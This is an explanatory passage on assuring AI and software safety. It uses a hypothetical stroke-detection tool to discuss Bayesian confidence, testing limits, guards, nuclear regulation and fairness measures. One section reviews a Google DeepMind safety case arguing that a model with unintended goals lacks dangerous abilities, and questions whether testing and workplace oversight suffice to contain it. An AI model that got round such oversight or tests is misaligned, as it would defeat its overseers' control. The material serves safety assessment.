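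To turn this into confidence in the claim, the assessor needs an initial estimate of how likely the claim is. If it initially seemed as likely to be true as false, the odds were 1 to 1, and multiplying by 3 makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

The developer then offers a second test, which the tool also passed. Taken alone, this test has the same probabilities as the first, but the assessor can multiply by 3 again only if the tests are independent, meaning that once the assessor knows whether the claim is true, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. These tests are not independent, because their scans came from the same hospitals. If the tool passed the first test despite being too inaccurate for this hospital, the most likely explanation is that those hospitals have easier patients, in which case it would probably pass the second test too.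 The assessor estimates that a tool that passed the first test has an 85% chance of passing the second if the claim is false, and a 95% chance if it is true.

| Second piece of evidence | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if the claim is false | Combined likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second test, wrongly treated as independent | 90% | 30% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |
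| Second test, allowing for the shared hospitals | 95% | 85% | 3 × 1.12 = 3.35 | 77% |
| Trial at this hospital, with the flags hidden from doctors | 90% | 10% | 3 × 9 = 27 | 96% |

The second test raises confidence by only two percentage points, while the trial raises it by 21. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that a second piece of evidence is most valuable when it would be surprising given the first alone, but not if the claim is also true. After the tool passed the first test, the assessor gave it a 92.5% chance of passing the second, but only a 70% chance of succeeding in the trial.

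A claim can remain improbable despite a high likelihood ratio if it was improbable to begin with. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, yet if only 1% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it. Similarly, an assessor who initially gave the claim about the stroke tool a 10% chance would reach only 25% after the first test and 75% after the trial.

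All these probabilities are judgements, and another assessor could choose different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, and think that much of the benefit comes from asking whether the evidence could have arisen even if the claim were false. In one of their examples, a program judges test results, but engineers validated it against an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation may be equally likely whether or not the program works for the new version, and would then have no weight. A hospital should be just as wary of test results from an earlier release of the stroke tool.

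Combining confidence across a whole safety case is difficult. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidence in each claim. Three claims held with 95% confidence give 86% for the top claim, but 20 such claims give only 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 more elaborate methods, all of which could produce implausible answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI case mainly for the comparisons it allows, and expresses doubt that the method can supply an absolute probability for the top claim. It also mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. For now, confidence figures are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

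### Counter-cases and residual risk

Someone who reads a persuasive argument from top to bottom tends to accept its framing. A counter-case is an argument for the opposite conclusion, ideally written by a different team. For the stroke tool, that team might start from the claim that patients will come to harm on night shifts, and look for evidence that tired doctors rely on the flags. The team has an easier job than the developer because it needs only one strong defeater, while the developer has to answer them all. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team working in complete isolation may produce objections unrelated to the original argument.

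The assessor judges whether the remaining doubts matter by estimating the risk each one poses, which is the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the tool misses 12 strokes a year and doctors catch 9 of them in time to treat them. Three patients a year would then be treated too late. The assessor can check whether the figure of nine is credible, and how many patients would have been treated too late without the tool. The assessor should also add the remaining risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one. The hospital or the regulator decides whether three late treatments a year are acceptable.

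Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the safety case and what they decided about deployment. The developer can then see whether the evaluators have misunderstood the system.

### The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that even if the model had goals its developers did not intend, it lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm. The main evidence was that the model performed poorly on tests of those abilities.

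Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft of the findings. Otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents. They came from outside the company but had little access and no power to delay a deployment. One co-author, Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable view of the method is not independent.

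**Scope.** The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The top claim covered every kind of severe harm, but most of the text dealt with only one way a model might cause it. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also left unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, listing 11 components, including the people who assign and approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model itself.

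The safety case did not define "severe harm" or dangerous levels of ability. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that, until society does so, a developer must state what its own safety case covers. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then rated the case as highly critical, because the possible harm was severe, exposure was broad and control was uncertain.

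The reviewers considered the behavioural test results moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 tests for one ability were variations on a single task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The stroke tool's second test had the same problem. The model might also have failed for unrelated reasons, such as poor use of its tools, or might have done better with different software around it. DeepMind had acknowledged that its human comparison figures came from few people and were noisy.

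**Unproven reliance on human oversight.** DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that AI systems would face oversight at least as effective. It had promised threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found a short analogy with human employees instead. They challenged the assumption about people by citing a faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a faulty software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample, but one is enough to refute a claim that severe harm cannot happen. The comparison with employees is also doubtful because AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than they can realistically check. DeepMind had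 listed several of these doubts itself, but had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable.

The reviewers turned their objections into three counter-cases. Two concerned the tests and the reliance on oversight. The third was that a company cannot justify deploying such a system just by testing the product. It also needs evidence about how it controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering, and trains and governs its staff.

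Not every step of the review was worth the effort. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found that doing so made them look at it from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. They gave their ratings in words instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. Team members had first read the case on their own and written down their doubts, which already included many of the findings, especially among the members with the most experience of AI and safety assurance. The structured work developed those doubts and added new ones, but experienced readers might have found some of the main problems in much less time. The reviewers note that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

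Barrett and colleagues write that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field" and are not unique to DeepMind. They call the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and its publication made their review possible. They also judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. Feakins and colleagues support the wider point, finding that work on frontier AI safety cases concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release and largely neglects earlier design decisions. They observe that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development, not merely because planes don't crash in tests. Both groups draw on traditional safety engineering, so their agreement partly reflects a shared view of what a safety case should be.

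### Language models as reviewers

Four person-months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases, which covered a lane-management system for cars, part of a self-driving system, an infusion pump and a messaging server. The models reviewed each case against four criteria, in rising order of difficulty:

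1. whether a reader can follow how the claims and evidence connect
2. whether the structure is free of errors such as circular arguments or missing evidence
3. whether the wording is complete and unambiguous
4. whether the argument is convincing, or defeaters undermine it.

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: a plain request, step-by-step instructions, and step-by-step instructions with a worked example. They ran each combination five times and collected 960 reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on scoring guidelines, and one then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

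Instructions made a large difference. The average score of DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, improved from 2.92 with plain requests to 1.95 with instructions and an example (lower is better). But it was much more useful for checking structure than for criticising the argument. With step-by-step instructions alone, its usefulness scores were 1.55 for structure and 2.7 for criticism.

All the models also made elementary mistakes, sometimes inventing problems or overlooking claims that had no support. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. When the models graded the cases themselves, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

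These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. The cases were also small (24 to 76 elements), and the scores depend largely on one person's judgement. Even with better models, the quality of a review is hard to measure. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who rated defeaters written by a language model in earlier work. The paper proposes automating the ratings, but if experts disagree about what makes a good defeater, it is hard to tell whether an automated rating is right.

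A language model can reasonably do the first pass through a long safety case. It can find duplicate labels and claims without evidence, trace which claims depend on which documents, and propose defeaters for a person to consider. It cannot judge evidence it has not been given, and in the study, models wrongly flagged references to outside documents as problems for this reason. Someone would still have to visit the emergency department and watch doctors use the stroke tool. A hospital also cannot treat several reviews by the same model as independent, since they may all miss the same problems. Yu and colleagues also warn that human reviewers may come to rely too much on the model's findings. An assessor can reduce that risk by writing down their own doubts before reading the model's output.

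## What testing can establish and how designers reduce what must be established

Honest, relevant evidence can still be insufficient. For failures that should be rare, an assessor can quickly calculate how many tests a claim needs, and the number is often more than anyone can run. Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before it arose in machine learning. One response was to design the system so that less depended on the part they could not test enough.

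### The limit after n tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the occasions when someone uses it. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it has just passed n tests, a large p is implausible, because such a run would have been unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so the largest p that remains plausible satisfies

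(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p. If p were any higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean that the true p has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that would also depend on how likely each value of p was before testing.

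A claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. That many tests is feasible for some claims about the stroke tool. For example, the hospital might want to know that the software loses no more than one scan in 10,000 between the scanner and the doctor's queue. A computer could replay 30,000 stored scans fairly quickly, and a short script could check that each one arrived. If one scan went missing, the limit would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester would need about 47,000 scans in total with no second loss.

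For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours it runs. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini quote this target for catastrophic failures in airliners in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), and argue that it is not unreasonable. Even if a system met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

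### The results of 1993 and 2016

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see such software fail. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

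Removing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli studied data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Extending the trend, they projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less.

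Littlewood and Strigini asked what a reasonable observer should believe after watching a system work perfectly. An observer who starts with no view and sees the system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. The observer can finish that test believing the system will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed it at the start.

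The best-known application to AI is *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The most that any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles, and Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety (*New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*).

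That is certainly true of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so by the same arithmetic a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one. But a fleet could fail this test and still be safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as they are would average three injuries over that distance and have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. To have an even chance of passing, a fleet would need an injury rate less than a quarter of the human one.

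The lowest software failure rate that anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Readers have often taken the 1993 results to set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having said so. Butler and Finelli had found an exception themselves. If a system handles only one input a day in use and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, their target takes 16 months of testing instead of a million years. The stroke tool is a system of this kind because it receives a few scans an hour and can process stored ones far faster.

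Littlewood and Strigini point out that once a computer can run millions of simulated tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the tester can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. It is easy to tell when the tool has lost a scan, but to tell that it has missed a stroke, somebody has to know that the patient had one. If the specialists who label the scans mislabel one in 200, no number of scans will show that the tool is wrong less often than that.

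### What the numbers assume

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. The 30,000 scans must be a random sample of those the hospital will produce, including blurred scans and scans from old machines. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability in one setting does not carry over to another, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding a setting is for software. A fleet's 275 million miles in dry suburbs would be weak evidence that it is safe on icy mountain roads.

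They also assume that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli treat the chance of failure per input as constant and note that a changing one would need even more testing. In principle, testing must start again after each update unless the developer can show that the old results still apply. Self-driving software changes often, so it may be very different by the end of the 275 million miles.

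According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety integrity level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor usually has some relevant evidence before seeing test results, for example that the developer has built similar products that worked well or followed a demanding process. Ordinary Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for such detail.

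Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who makes one or two modest statements about the failure rate and then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the method.

Take the claim that the stroke tool's software loses no more than one scan in 10,000. Suppose the developer's record makes the assessor 90% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 100,000. The assessor knows nothing else. In the worst case that fits this statement, good software loses exactly one scan in 100,000, and bad software loses very slightly more than one in 10,000, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. The odds that the claim is true begin at 9 to 1. After n scans without a loss they are

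9 × (0.99999 / 0.9999)^n

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 scans. The table shows how much the number of scans depends on the starting point.

| Initial confidence that the software loses no more than 1 scan in 100,000 | Scans without a loss needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

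When initial confidence is weak, the method requires more tests than the 3/n rule does. The two are not strictly comparable, because the method's 95% is a degree of belief in the claim, while the 3/n rule's 95% describes how surprising the test results would be if the claim were false. The initial statement must also concern a failure rate lower than the target. If the assessor says only that the software probably meets the target, then in the worst case good software fails at exactly the target rate and bad software at a rate just above it, and no number of tests can tell them apart.

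A developer who starts with 90% confidence instead of 50% needs over 24,000 fewer tests, so the assessor should find out where that confidence came from. The obvious source is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts out ignorant and then sees a method succeed on n products out of n should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes without a failure. Each success means a product that loses no more than one scan in 100,000, and the 3/n rule requires 300,000 scans to show that for each product. Few developers could produce such a record. Even if one did, the assessor would have to judge whether the new product is similar enough to the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs.

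A developer might point instead to a rigorous process. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that, by 2011, users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what following its recommended practices shows about the reliability of the result. The assessor should also check that the developer's confidence does not come from the same tests used in the calculation, since that would count them twice.

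### Making the safety case depend less on the AI

If nobody can show that a component is reliable enough, a designer can change what the component has to achieve. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design systems whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities they can't measure. Designers commonly do this with AI in three ways.

The designer can limit the AI's authority. A system that advises does less damage on its own than one that acts, and a system that acts slowly or only within certain bounds does less than one without such limits. For example, the stroke tool is allowed to reorder the queue but not to remove a scan from it.

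The designer can also add a guard, a simple device that checks the AI's output or the state of the world and intervenes when a limit is about to be crossed. The guard only has to detect danger, which is often much easier than finding the right answer. Suppose the hospital programs the queue so that any scan still unread after 30 minutes goes to the top. This timer would take a few lines of conventional code and would limit how long the AI's ranking can delay anyone. It would largely answer the earlier defeater about patients whose scans move down the queue.

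Finally, the designer can keep a conventional protection system that works whether or not the AI does. For example, an AI might adjust a chemical plant to run more efficiently while the existing pressure valves and shutdown switches stay in place. The AI can still waste money, but it has to defeat the valves before it can cause an explosion.

A guard can reduce the reliability that the AI needs by a large factor. Imagine an AI program that steers a crane in a waste store, where the operator will accept no more than one collision in a million lifts. The guard is a distance sensor that cuts the power when the crane gets too close to a wall. If it misses one dangerous approach in 1,000, and misses them independently of what caused the AI's error, the AI can make a dangerous error on one lift in 1,000:

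1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Without the guard, a company applying the 3/n rule would need three million lifts without a dangerous error. With the guard, it needs 3,000 lifts to test the AI and 3,000 staged approaches to test the guard, which it can complete in a few weeks. Two separate 95% limits give somewhat less than 95% confidence that both hold.

### When the AI and the guard fail together

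The calculation holds only if the guard fails independently of the AI. Suppose that 1% of the AI's dangerous errors happen in thick dust, and that the same dust blinds the distance sensor. The guard then misses all of that 1%, plus one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 11 in every 1,000 errors.

| Design | Dangerous errors the AI may make | Lifts without an error needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
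| Guard that fails independently | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Same guard, with 1% of the AI's errors in dust that blinds it | 1 in 11,000 | 33,000 |

If the company has tested the AI only to one error in 1,000, the crane will collide eleven times as often as stated in the safety case.

The assessor could try to rule this out by testing the guard against the AI's real errors. Showing that the guard misses no more than one in 1,000 of them would take 3,000 errors, and an AI that errs once in every 1,000 lifts would need three million lifts to produce them. The guard was supposed to make that many lifts unnecessary. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about backup programs in general. Unless an assessor can assume independence, someone has to measure how often the parts fail together, and that rate must be as low as the target for the whole system. In their example, each program fails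 once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

Experiments have shown that even programs written by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

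AI components have further common causes of failure. ONR's 2021 report calculates that if five sensors are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote among them is right 99.1% of the time. But rain can degrade all five, and all five may fail to recognise an object that never appeared in the training data. The report considers rain less serious because it tends to produce inconsistent errors that the system can notice, whereas sensors that all fail to recognise the same object agree with one another.

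A good guard therefore differs from the AI as much as possible in its sensors, its method and the people who build it. The distance sensor would be a better guard if it worked by touch or by counting the turns of the crane's motor, because neither depends on clear air. The assessor could then argue from physics that dust cannot affect it, instead of trying to count failures too rare to see.

### How Britain's nuclear regulator judges software

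The nuclear industry has relied on this kind of design for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 under which a safety case could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The protection system of the Sizewell B power station, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, needed a failure probability of one in ten million. Something other than the software therefore had to reduce the probability of failure by a further factor of 1,000.

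British nuclear law, like the offshore rules, mostly sets goals. Operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects a justification with two legs:

- **Production excellence** concerns how the makers built the system. They should follow accepted standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function.
- **Independent confidence-building measures** come from people outside the production team. They check the finished software and the test programme, preferably with different techniques from those the makers used.

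Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, summarises the second leg as techniques "independently conducted, diverse from production". The reasoning is similar to that for guards. Makers and checkers who use the same tools and think the same way will probably overlook the same faults.

Both legs are hard to apply to machine learning. AI standards are too new for anyone to know how much following them helps. Developers can't test every function of a model that has no full specification. An independent team can check conventional code by reading it line by line, but reading a model's millions of numerical weights won't show the team how the model reaches a decision. The team's most useful contribution, like a notified body's, may be test data that the developer has never seen.

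ONR's 2021 report also found an older problem with the guidance, which does not make clear whether production excellence shows that the software is fit for use or only that its makers worked well. It is similarly unclear about what the independent leg shows. As with the airliner guidelines, nobody wrote down which claims each leg supports, so it is difficult to say what an AI developer should do instead.

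Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026), written for ONR, suggests that the regulator consider replacing the two legs with detailed claims, arguments and evidence about particular properties of the system. ONR has not yet done so. The 2023 version of its inspectors' guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, made no technical changes, and the next major review is due in December 2026.

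### Grading AI by autonomy and by how visible its failures are

The route map proposes that the amount of evidence should depend on two features of an AI system, one of which is autonomy. Systems that inform or advise get a low grade, systems with limited control a medium one, and fully autonomous systems a high one. The grades are relative, and Adelard warns that even an advisory system can be very dangerous if it misleads operators during a critical decision.

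The other is whether anyone would notice a failure. A failure is detectable if a conventional guard would catch it or a person would easily notice it. It is undetectable if finding it takes deep analysis or if the output is "plausible but wrong".

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

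Adelard left the frequency of failures out of the table because it may be very hard to estimate, for example when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. This is a sensible response to the 3/n rule, because an assessor who can't establish a failure rate can often still establish whether a guard would detect the failure.

The stroke tool controls only the order of the queue, so its autonomy is limited and its autonomy grade would be medium. But when it misses a stroke, the result looks exactly like a correct decision not to flag a healthy patient. If the hospital counted as a nuclear plant, the second grade would be high.

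Adelard suggests that the industry begin with the least critical uses and move on as it gains experience. It describes four kinds of system:

1. AI that poses minimal safety risk, such as a program that predicts when parts will need maintenance. The safety case must show that it cannot interfere with safety functions.
2. AI with a safety-related role that guards can reliably contain, such as a controller with hard limits on its output.
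3. AI that guards cannot fully contain, but whose failures have tolerable consequences, for instance because the plant can always fall back to a safe state. A simpler model that people can understand might have a veto over a more complex one.
4. AI in a safety-critical role, where the operator argues that using it reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Designers might have to choose a more explainable model over a better-performing one.

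Research is needed for all four, and AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases, in which it identifies what is missing. In the proposed second phase, regulators would accept the first AI components, in systems that need only modest reliability.

Adelard notes that even a low-risk AI system with no safety function can give so many false alarms that it distracts the operators, and staff may gradually lose skills they no longer practise.

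### The regulators' sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a set of discussions in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes one that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR, the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator met four nuclear companies and drafted parts of mock assurance cases. They considered only models that perform a single task and stop learning before deployment.

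Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed using AI to help inspect welds. At present, a radiographer examines X-ray images for pores, cracks and similar defects that could let radioactive material leak. One AI component would separate images with defects from those without, and another would classify the defects as acceptable or needing action. The radiographer would review every image with a defect classified as needing action, but only a sample of those the AI had cleared.

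The target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, this takes only about 30 defective welds, all correctly detected. Testing can establish a claim this modest, although even 30 suitable examples may be hard to find because nuclear welders make few bad welds. The scarcity also affects training, and the project team discussed whether defects from other industries or artificial images could make up for the shortage.

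A detection rate of 90% also means that the AI could miss up to one serious defect in ten and clear the image. If the radiographer samples 5% of the cleared images, 95% of the missed defects will get past the radiographer too. The weld's safety must then depend on later inspections and on barriers that contain a leak. The safety case is workable because the AI is one of several safeguards, and the case has to show that the others don't fail for the same reason.

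Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed using AI to sort waste. The AI would use cameras to pick out particular items that people now find by eye, and a separate gamma detector without AI would check the radioactivity of the items the AI identified. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items. The manual process it would replace makes no errors in where waste ends up, and the companies want no such errors with the AI either.

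The gamma detector is a good example of a guard, because it measures radiation and so has little in common with a camera. As described, however, it checks the items that the AI picked, so it would catch a wrongly picked item, but an overlooked item might never reach it. With a detection rate of 80%, the overlooked items matter more. An assessor would want to know where they go and whether a second detector checks them.

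The regulators found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing rules. But they said that this was not a formal regulatory position, that they had limited information, and that each system's safety would depend on its detailed design. The sandbox therefore did not show that either system is safe enough. The government had funded it partly to speed up the use of AI, which may explain why the report's tone is more enthusiastic than its findings. ONR says it is optimistic partly because, in some of the uses, the AI did not play a significant part in the overall process, so other steps partly made up for its failures.

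ONR's summary of its wider research is more cautious. ONR reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. It sees signs that designers may be able to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications by combining AI with other technology.

### Errors that a guard cannot recognise

A guard works when danger looks different from normal operation. A crane near a wall and a scan that has waited 30 minutes are both easy to identify without knowing what the AI should have done. A guard for the stroke tool could also reject a blurred image, a scan of the wrong body part or a file from an unfamiliar scanner. But many of the tool's errors look like normal operation. To catch a small stroke that the tool had overlooked in a clear image of a head, the guard would have to detect strokes itself, and it would then need its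 own safety case.

The hospital could use a second AI model as the guard. This might catch some of the misses, but if both developers trained on scans from the same few hospitals, both models may fail on the same unusual patients. The calculation for the dusty crane would apply here, but nobody has measured the share of common failures, and it could be much higher than 1%. The doctor is the other check on a plausible error, but Adelard warns against assuming that a person will step in when a wrong output looks just like a right one.

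A guard cannot ensure fairness either, but for a different reason. It examines one output at a time, and a missed stroke in a woman looks no more unfair than a missed stroke in a man. The unfairness shows only in error rates over many patients, such as the 8% and 6% in the earlier example. A program could track these rates and sound an alarm when the gap grew too wide. But it would need to know which patients had really had strokes, someone would have to decide how wide is too wide, and the alarm would sound only after the tool had missed the strokes that triggered it.

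## Checking a claim of fairness

The stroke tool's second sub-claim, that the tool is fair across patient groups, is too vague to test until someone decides which groups to compare, which harm to count, how to measure that harm and how large a gap to allow. A checkable version might read: "On scans from this hospital, the share of strokes that the tool misses is no more than three percentage points higher in women than in men, or in patients over 75 than in younger ones."

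| Choice | For the stroke tool | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men; patients over and under 75 | Why these groups and not, say, ethnic groups? Do past incidents point to others? |
| Harm | Late treatment after a missed stroke | Does anyone else lose out, such as patients whose scans move down the queue? |
| Measure | Missed strokes as a share of all strokes | Does it follow the harm? How does anyone know who really had a stroke? |
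| Threshold | Three percentage points | How many patients would a gap of that size harm in a year? |
| Who chose | The hospital's safety committee, with patient representatives | Did they have the authority, and did they choose before they saw the results? |

The timing matters because a developer who already has the results can look for a measure that the tool passes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions this worry about hiring software and calls it "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who repeat an analysis until it gives a publishable answer. A dated record of the choices is easy to keep and is evidence that the developer did not do this.

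The measure also depends on the labels. If the specialists who labelled the test scans tend to overlook strokes in women, those strokes aren't counted, and the tool's miss rate for women looks lower than it is. The assessor should therefore look for a reference that doesn't share this weakness, such as a later scan or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

### Three measures of fairness

Most statistical measures of fairness compare the probability of an event in one group with its probability in another. Below, P(flag | A) is the probability that the tool flags a scan, given that the patient belongs to group A.

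Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, means that the tool flags the same share of each group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

This makes little sense for the stroke tool, because older people have more strokes and should be flagged more often. It is more appealing in hiring, where a gap in selection rates may reflect past discrimination. But a developer can satisfy it artificially. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer who corrects a biased hiring model by programming it to pick a woman for every man it picks. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the selection rates will match, even if the model chooses the women almost at random.

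Equal error rates takes account of who really had a stroke. It has two parts, one for missed strokes and one for false alarms:

P(no flag | stroke, A) = P(no flag | stroke, B)

P(flag | no stroke, A) = P(flag | no stroke, B)

Doctors more often quote sensitivity, the share of strokes the tool finds, or one minus the miss rate. The second line compares false-positive rates.

Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally trustworthy whichever group the patient belongs to:

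P(stroke | flag, A) = P(stroke | flag, B)

A doctor deciding how urgently to read a flagged scan would want this measure, while a patient who has had a stroke would care more about the miss rate.

### Why a tool usually cannot satisfy all three

Suppose 10% of scans from younger patients and 20% of scans from older patients show a stroke. In both groups, the tool finds 80% of the strokes (its sensitivity), and 80% of its flags are correct (its predictive value). The table shows the results for 1,000 scans from each group.

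| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 100 | 200 |
| Strokes the tool flags | 80 | 160 |
| All flags, of which 80% are correct | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 20 | 40 |
| Patients without a stroke | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20/900 = 2.2% | 40/800 = 5% |

An older patient who has not had a stroke is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. The developer did not cause this by choosing bad data or a bad model. For any tool,

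false-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × sensitivity

where prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition. If two groups have the same sensitivity and predictive value, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever prevalence does. The false-positive rates can then match only if the tool never raises a false alarm at all.

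The developer could instead equalise sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If these were 80% and 2.2% in both groups, a flag would be right 80% of the time for younger patients and 90% of the time for older ones. Equalising selection rates would do more damage. If the tool flagged 10% of each group, it would flag only 100 older patients, so it would miss at least half of the 200 with strokes.

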